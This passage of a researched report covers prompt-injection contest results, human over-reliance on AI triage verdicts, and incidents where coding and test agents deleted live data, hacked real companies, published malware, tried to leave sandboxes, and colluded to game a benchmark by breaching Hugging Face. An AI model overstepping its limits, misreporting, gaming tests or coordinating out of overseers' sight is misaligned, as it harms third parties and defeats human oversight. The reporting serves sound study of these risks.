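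Attempts succeeded 2.5% of the time in coding scenarios and 4.8% in scenarios where agents used other tools, such as email. By model, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, in which contestants got every model to break every type of rule they targeted.

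Attacks that succeeded on one model often worked on others too. Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 successful attacks against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can beat the best model can therefore probably beat the others, including those from other developers.

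The contest was easier than a real attack in one way, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn per attempt, so they couldn't adjust an attack partway through. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day could still fail often at a rate of 0.5%.

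### What repeated attempts add

A separate Gray Swan benchmark measured how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defenses 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The lower measured rates suggest that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and a company that knew which situations were harder to attack could use the model mainly in those.

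VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates on a Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts, of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser failed in all 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 random trials would allow a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The rule assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but an attacker will look for one that doesn't. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers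 who adapted to published defenses got past them. According to Dziemian and colleagues, these included defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%.

### Do larger or longer-reasoning models resist better?

Size alone is an unreliable defense. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, the largest undefended model resisted attacks on movie-review sorting far better than the smallest, but making the spam filter model about 50 times larger increased the attacker's success. Among the 13 models in the Gray Swan contest, scores on hard science questions were only weakly correlated with resistance to attack, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better, which may reflect shared training methods.

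*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that larger models greatly increase the computing needed for attacks that already require a lot of it, but give minimal protection against ready-made templates, which require little. Attackers can also develop a computing-heavy attack on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

Longer reasoning helps more consistently. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that giving two OpenAI models more time to reason cut attackers' success rate toward zero in many cases, with some important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made them easier to attack if the attacker could see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps less when a model is poorly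 defended to begin with.

In Go, increasing KataGo's lookahead from 4,096 to 10 million positions only reduced the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%, and each move then took over an hour on a powerful home computer. A SOC deciding whether to disconnect a machine can rarely wait that long.

### Who gains more from added computing

Howe and colleagues found that for a model of any given size, the attacker's success rate rises if attacker and defender both double their compute. But the attacker's advantage was smaller with larger models, and if that trend continued, a large enough model would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

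In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed their data and estimated that the computing needed to push attack success below 10% grows as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>, where *N* is model size. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing for defensive training but about ten times as much for its original training, so defense would take a smaller share of the total. The estimate covers only one family of older models against a known attack, and Canale does not extend it to today's leading models.

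Most of the work of defending against an unknown attack is finding it. In the nine rounds of Go training, producing new attackers took 18 times as much computing as teaching the defender to beat them. Contests can spread this work, since the organizers pass successful attacks on to the developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times in 2026, and that developers are jointly funding a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agents in the form customers use.

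## Studies of analysts who work with AI advice

Organizations that use AI for triage usually have a person check its verdicts before acting on them. This safeguard depends on people noticing when the AI is wrong, and psychologists have long known that they often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment would have differed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias has led people in aviation and similar work to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the first an error of omission and the second an error of commission. Accepting a triage agent's wrong "harmless" verdict is a little of both, because the analyst follows bad advice and so misses an attack.

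### A trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 professional security analysts on emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent in the trial. Large companies can receive hundreds or thousands of such reports a week, and most are harmless. In a random sample of 93 emails reported by Microsoft staff, experts judged 11 to be malicious.

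Each analyst sorted 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it had labeled malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got their emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so there were no errors to study, and Bono added two to each queue. One was a harmless email labeled malicious and the other a malicious email labeled harmless, each with a plausible explanation. The resulting verdicts resembled those of an agent that catches 80% of threats. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "harmless" ones were correct. All the analysts could earn more by being fast and accurate, and catching a threat earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless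 email.

With an agent that made no errors, analysts who read only the emails it flagged found 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the control group. With a less accurate agent and more threats in the queue, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

The cost shows up when the agent is wrong. The table gives the share of analysts who reached the same verdict as the agent.

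| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so Bono reasonably says that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts. "Harmless" verdicts had a much stronger effect. Without them, analysts would have flagged a third of the harmless emails. The verdicts reduced these false alarms, but they also made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss a real threat.

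The 46% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, because each analyst saw only one planted miss. The planted misses were emails that the agent had actually classified correctly. Emails that fool an agent are probably harder for people too, and if so, both groups would miss more of them.

### Closing "harmless" verdicts unread

Microsoft's product closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono concludes that this is the right policy because analysts who see a "harmless" verdict are likely to agree with it anyway. Microsoft has an interest in that conclusion, but Bono also published the figures needed to test it.

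Suppose 845 reported emails include 100 threats, about the same proportion as in Microsoft's sample, and the agent catches 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms. The trial's rates and times then imply roughly these results:

| Arrangement | Threats missed | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close "harmless" verdicts unread | 30 | 11 | 6 |
| Informed analysts check everything | 19 | 110 | 27 |
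| No AI | 18 | 260 | 33 |

In the first row, the agent misses 20 threats and analysts wrongly dismiss 12% of the 80 it flags, which adds about ten more missed threats. In the second row, analysts still dismiss those ten, but they catch 54% of the threats the agent missed, so nine of the 20 go undetected. In the third row, unaided analysts miss 18% of one set of threats and 17% of the other.

After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono found that the shares of threats caught with automatic closing and with no AI differed by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the gap between the first two rows is stronger. Even allowing for the small sample, informed analysts would recover between eight and 13 of the agent's 20 misses. Bono's claim that there is "little benefit" in showing analysts these emails therefore doesn't hold for an agent this fallible.

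Bono replies that analysts' time is worth more elsewhere. Checking everything takes 21 more hours and catches 11 more threats, or about two hours per additional threat. According to Bono, some organizations may have found too few threats per hour to spare analysts for reported phishing at all. If nobody would otherwise read the emails, catching 70 threats in six hours is a large improvement. Moehring, an academic quoted in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, similarly suggests automating decisions where the AI's confidence is high and moving people to harder cases.

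But spending two hours of an analyst's time does a company much less harm than an intruder can do with one stolen password. A company with enough analysts should probably have them check the agent's work, at least if the agent misses a fifth of threats.

The answer changes if the agent improves enough to catch 99 of 100 threats. Reading the "harmless" emails would then recover about half a threat for roughly the same effort, or around 40 hours per threat. The analysts would be the weaker part of the system, because they would dismiss about 12 real threats that the agent had flagged, while the agent would miss one. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their model of full review.

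Companies could also hide the agent's verdict from analysts. Unaided analysts missed only 17% of the planted threats, so analysts who read the "harmless" emails without knowing the verdict might miss three of the 20 instead of nine. They would raise many more false alarms, and the company would have to mix in some flagged emails so that they could not guess the verdict. Bono did not test this, but earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on an AI's mistaken recommendations when they have to decide before seeing them.

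### An AI assistant in a university SOC

Analysts in a trial know that no real network depends on their answers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead describes 14 months of fieldwork in the working SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students joined as analysts and built an AI assistant, the Companion, to take over the tedious part of triage. The Companion searches the logs, finds out who owns a device, checks the reputation of outside addresses, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation.

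All of its tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes an investigation without breaking anything. But if it wrongly judges an intrusion harmless and the analyst believes it, the analyst will leave the intruder in place.

In the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to experienced colleagues and analyzed 108 tickets in detail. Six analysts used it on those tickets, but three of them handled 100. The analysts reused some or all of its text in 91% of their final reports. They kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%, so the 91% is evidence that they found the drafts useful, not that they trusted the AI's judgment. They often pasted in nearly the whole draft and deleted only the recommended action.

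Most of the disagreements involved alerts that the Companion had labeled uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of those 40 as harmless, and 15 of the 26 came from the same detection rule, which is triggered by a service that lets outsiders connect to a private computer. Students at the university run such services all the time, though one might be alarming on a company network. The analysts knew this about the students, but the information was not in any log the Companion could search.

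The two verdicts directly contradicted each other in seven tickets, and each time the Companion's verdict was "malicious" while the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear AI error. The alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion reported that malware as though someone had found it on the university's computer. The other six were judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no reason to go further.

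Banstola and colleagues take these corrections as some reassurance that analysts don't trust the AI blindly. The corrections are reassuring about false alarms, but the counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, so a missed intrusion would not appear in the results. Even if a recheck had confirmed all 38, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have avoided the strange ones.

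As in Microsoft's trial, analysts question an alarm, which would create work for them, more readily than an all-clear, which lets them move on.

### Evidence that is easy to check

In the first four weeks, the university's analysts gave the Companion only three tickets, even though the researchers were satisfied with its output. The early drafts described the result of each lookup in text that the language model could have made up. One analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which defeated the purpose of having the Companion do them.

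On May 28, 2026, the researchers added a feature that takes a screenshot of each page the Companion consults. Analysts had always attached such screenshots to their own reports. Analysts then used the Companion more, and over the last four weeks they ran about 48% of the SOC's tickets through it.

A screenshot matters because checking it takes less effort than doing the work again. A separate program takes the screenshot, and the Companion's text-only model can't fake an image, so the analyst can confirm in a few seconds that a reputation service has flagged an address. If the Companion only reports the flag in text, the analyst has to look it up to confirm it. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* supports this reasoning. AI explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

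*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways for AI to help fact-checkers. Showing them the evidence an AI had gathered but not its conclusion raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. No other form of help in the experiment improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

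*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked the work of AI agents. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely changed their final accuracy. This could be worse than no change if the added confidence leads a company to let the agent do more.

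Screenshots also confirm individual facts, not the reasoning that connects them. When the Companion mistook malware described in the alert's background reading for something on the university's computer, it looked that malware up. A screenshot of the result would have been genuine but irrelevant. Screenshots also can't show a search that the AI should have made but didn't. Easily checked evidence is therefore better at exposing what the AI made up than what it left out, and omissions are more likely to cause a missed attack.

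### How often bad advice misleads people

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a nonprofit industry group, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience in security operations centers to investigate two alerts with either an AI product from Dropzone AI or ordinary tools. Dropzone supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of the AI group reached the right conclusion about the first alert, compared with 68% of the other group. On the second alert, 85% of the AI group and 63% of the other group did. The AI group also finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Thoroughness fell on the second alert, by 16% in the AI group and 29% in the other. The Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, which seems doubtful after only one earlier alert. The second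 alert may have been harder.

According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the groups with and without AI were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. The group without AI made many more mistakes, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here, although the article presents the similar ratings as a sign that AI did not create false assurance. A trial has to include wrong answers from the AI to test whether people notice them. Bono's did, but the Alliance's accounts mention no planted errors.

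Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, studied how the effect of AI help changes with task difficulty. Eleven master's students did a set of security tasks without AI, and ten others did the same tasks with any language model they liked. The AI group did better on easy and medium tasks. For example, 88% of them recognized one legitimate email as safe, compared with 18% of the other group. Results were mixed on hard tasks, such as matching defenses to threats. Students with AI often recommended redundancy (spare systems) against stealthy intrusions and unknown software flaws, where it does little good.

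That is weak evidence that AI misleads people on hard problems. There were 21 students, so a few individuals could have produced the result, and the two groups also differed in age. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers better evidence, though not from security. On 122 questions where an AI had low confidence, showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. But when people saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

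Expertise seems to make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy, West Point, followed such advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it tested experts doing their own kind of work. Many of the other nine tested paid online participants judging matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

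Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while good advice corrected a wrong judgment in only 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% can't be compared directly with the 46% in Microsoft's trial, because the 7% is a share of all assessments and the 46% is a share of only the cases where the AI was wrong.

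### Does better AI make reviewers worse?

There are two reasons to expect review to weaken as AI improves. First, reviewers find errors less often, so checking feels pointless. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the same happened with cyberattacks in an experiment using simulated office email. Second, the remaining errors are likely to be subtler, because a better system avoids the obvious ones.

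In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua turns the first reason into a simple model. A reviewer can accept the AI's answer or make an effort to find the right one, and the effort is worthwhile only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose that means more than a 10% chance of error. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right on each case, the reviewer checks every answer and no errors get through. If it has a 95% chance, the reviewer never checks, and 5% of the final answers are wrong. The more accurate AI therefore leads to more wrong answers, even though the reviewer has acted sensibly.

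Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon which concludes that keeping reviewers vigilant costs much more as AI errors become rarer. As a rough illustration, if a careful check takes $1 worth of effort and the company pays only for errors found, the reward for each error has to be at least $10 when one answer in ten is wrong and $1,000 when one in 1,000 is.

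Dell'Acqua also ran an experiment in which he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and gave them AI advice of varying quality, or none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and were more likely to follow its recommendation automatically. He reports that they also made less accurate decisions than recruiters with a worse AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, is skeptical about the last finding. He worked out these accuracy rates from Dell'Acqua's results:

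| Help given | AI alone | Recruiters with this help |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with AI differ by only one percentage point. Dell'Acqua also described the two systems to the recruiters differently, which could have affected how they behaved. Collins thinks the effect on time and effort is more likely to be real. He is most struck that recruiters using the better AI were 74% accurate, when the AI alone was 85% accurate, and he would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

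That conclusion is fair when all mistakes do about the same harm, but in security they don't. A reviewer might wrongly overrule an AI on ten minor alerts but stop it from disconnecting a hospital server. That reviewer makes the final decisions less accurate overall but may still be well worth having.

No experiment appears to have tested this directly by giving security analysts AI systems of different quality. Bono's trial used a single level of accuracy, which the analysts knew. The 46% miss rate therefore applies to analysts who expected one "harmless" verdict in 20 to be wrong, and those who expected one in 1,000 to be wrong might hardly check the verdicts.

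The damage from weaker review alone is limited, though. Suppose an agent wrongly clears 100 threats and analysts miss 46 of them. If a better agent wrongly cleared only ten and analysts missed them all, ten threats would get through instead of 46. With an improvement that large, total harm would rise only if the company also gave the agent more work or more access.

### Loss of skill

An inattentive reviewer can start paying attention again as soon as someone gives them a reason to look, but lost skill takes longer to restore. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which sustained use of AI reduced people's critical thinking and their ability to recognize abnormalities. It also warns that people who always use AI for a task may never acquire the expertise needed to take over when the AI fails.

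Many security analysts learn the job by doing triage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that automating entry-level work could remove this training. It cites a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the people supervising automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. The argument is based on this analogy rather than on measurements of security analysts.

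The little evidence from security is mixed. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people without security expertise were better at spotting phishing and intrusions with AI help, and kept some of the improvement when they went back to working alone. But they relied on the AI more in complex cases. It is also easier to show that beginners learn from an assistant than that experts slowly lose a skill, which would take years to study.

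How analysts use AI probably matters as well. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analyzed ten months of data from the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Each analyst averaged only about seven questions a month, mostly for routine tasks such as interpreting technical data or editing text. Analysts who use AI this way still do most of the investigating themselves.

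The university's analysts relied on it more. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That analyst had already learned the job, because the SOC's managers gave access only to people they considered experienced. Most of the analysts are students who stay for one or two years, so within a couple of years almost everyone who learned triage before the Companion arrived will have left. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article, an academic named Tambe suggests taking the AI away from time to time so that people keep practicing.

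## Incidents in which AI agents damaged or entered real systems

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application from plain-English requests, and he described the incident in posts on X. The agent could change the live database directly because Replit did not yet keep live data separate from test data. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the records of about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said such a deletion should never have been possible.

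The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain its actions will usually produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

### Lost data and a cloud outage

The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works on the user's own computer, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. Gupta lost only some experimental files, because the agent had access to little else. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who describes a general pattern in which an agent makes one wrong decision and then makes things worse by acting on it.

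In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live course site of the online school DataTalks.Club, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the school, had let the agent manage his cloud servers. A file listing the existing servers was missing, so the agent built duplicates, and Grigorev asked it to delete them. After he supplied the missing file, the agent ran a command that removed everything on the list. Amazon found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later. In his account, Grigorev blamed himself for relying on the agent too much and letting it run such commands.

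In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, reported a similar loss. His coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a password. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The key also worked on live systems, and the deletion erased the live data and the backups stored beside it in seconds. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, the hosting company, whose keys allowed far more than he had realized. Railway later recovered the data.

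The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a service run by Amazon's cloud division had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected only a cost-reporting service in one region of China.

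Amazon is right that permissions set the limit on the damage, here and in the other cases, but the agent is still partly to blame. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, though few would do so to fix a small fault. In the formula for expected harm, permissions determine the average damage and the agent's judgment determines the error rate. To divide the blame properly, Amazon would need to know how often engineers with the same access make the same mistake.

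Luck also affected how much damage the agents did. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane recovered their data because a copy survived somewhere the agent had not touched. Without those copies, the same errors would have caused far larger losses.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The agents in those cases had permission to access the systems involved. But in 2026, several AI developers reported that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

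Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such cases on July 30, and Anthropic added a fourth on September 9. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

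- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the data on its assigned target. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account. This happened in four separate runs.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched the internet for a replacement, broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it recognized that the company was real.
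- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from it to enter the company's live database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target in January 2026. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and seven further attempts failed. It then took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

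Anthropic said in July that the models had got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. But they were unusually persistent, with runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An older model that gave up after 20 minutes would have done no harm. Staying on a task for many hours is one of the main ways agents have improved, and here it gave them time to find something they shouldn't have touched.

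### A revised explanation

In its first account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the internet as part of it. On that view, Anthropic and Irregular were mainly at fault, and the models' mistake was understandable.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to continue the task even when that could cause harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

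The strongest evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces real, while the model had clearly labeled only about 1% as real during the run. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly but failed to do so during the task.

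The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that it had reached the live public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

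Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. The 40% figure may be the most worrying in the assessment for companies that write their limits into an agent's instructions at the start of a long job.

The other models failed for partly different reasons. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed, so further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the share to zero. The internal research model seems to have failed because it had no way to end a broken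 task without penalty. When researchers offered it a command for doing so, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target.

In July, Anthropic cautiously noted that its most recent model was the only one to stop by itself after recognizing a real target, which would fit a pattern of better behavior in more advanced models. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were correlated, it might never stop. Either way, the single good outcome did not show that the model would reliably stop.

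These findings are the company's own. In September, METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. A separate METR review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on an internal Anthropic document from August, so it can't confirm the company's account of what happened.

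### Harm did not simply follow capability

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to find out how other models would behave. In one, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems, and the researchers counted the runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party. In another, a model doing ordinary software work could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in.

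| Model | Severely harmful action in hacking exercise | Attempt to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Harm did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Mythos 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, but Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the group, did not have the highest rates. In the hacking exercise, the rate rose from about a fifth to four-fifths and then fell to a third. The models rank differently in the sandbox test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst there too, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often.

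Training explains some of the difference. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on tasks designed to teach respect for boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so the company chose it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the boundary tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. The decision is understandable, because an agent that stops to ask questions is usually annoying, and the ordinary tests did not show what the company was giving up.

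The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This isn't dangerous in the same way as knowingly harming real systems, but an agent that allows itself anything in a simulation is safe only if it can reliably recognize one. Mythos 5 had also justified its actions by saying its surroundings were simulated, when it was acting on the real internet.

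### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026, during another test. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not give an attacker the required access. METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization, later reconstructed what the agents did. They report that many of the agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

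The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared internal system, and about 1,200 of them eventually used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

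OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines.

News reports first said that the agents had broken in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents didn't use those answers because they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had found each one, and they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the test or breaking into a real company.

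OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In May, agents whose tasks were blocked began leaving each other notes, and an internal team saw some of them reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool correctly raised an alarm and staff traced it to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call wrongly advised that the run did not need to stop. By early July, agents had taken control of the shared system and overloaded it until it failed. The company repaired the system and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents found another way out within days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in ended.

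OpenAI chose the dates the independent report covered and could remove nonpublic information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free computing for their experiments.

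In a simulation by Anthropic, none of the company's released models carried out a simplified version of the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that the agents were gaming the test, and it suggests that the cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests are relevant to how models behave outside them. It doesn't show that the OpenAI models had learned to cheat in the same way.

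### Similar cases at other developers

More cases followed within weeks. TechTarget reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered an outside company's systems during a security test, and that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. These developers train their models separately, so the problem can't come from one company's methods alone. But their tests all give the model a hacking task, remove its safeguards and rely on a barrier to contain it, so they are a poor sample of what agents do at work.

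### The missing denominator

A single case can prove that a failure is possible. The Replit case showed that an agent can delete live data despite a clear instruction not to. A case can also reveal causes, especially if someone replays it and changes one condition at a time, as Anthropic did. It can't show how often the failure happens, because that requires counting the times it could have happened but didn't. The reports on Replit and PocketOS don't give the number of other agents that had the same access that week and worked without trouble.

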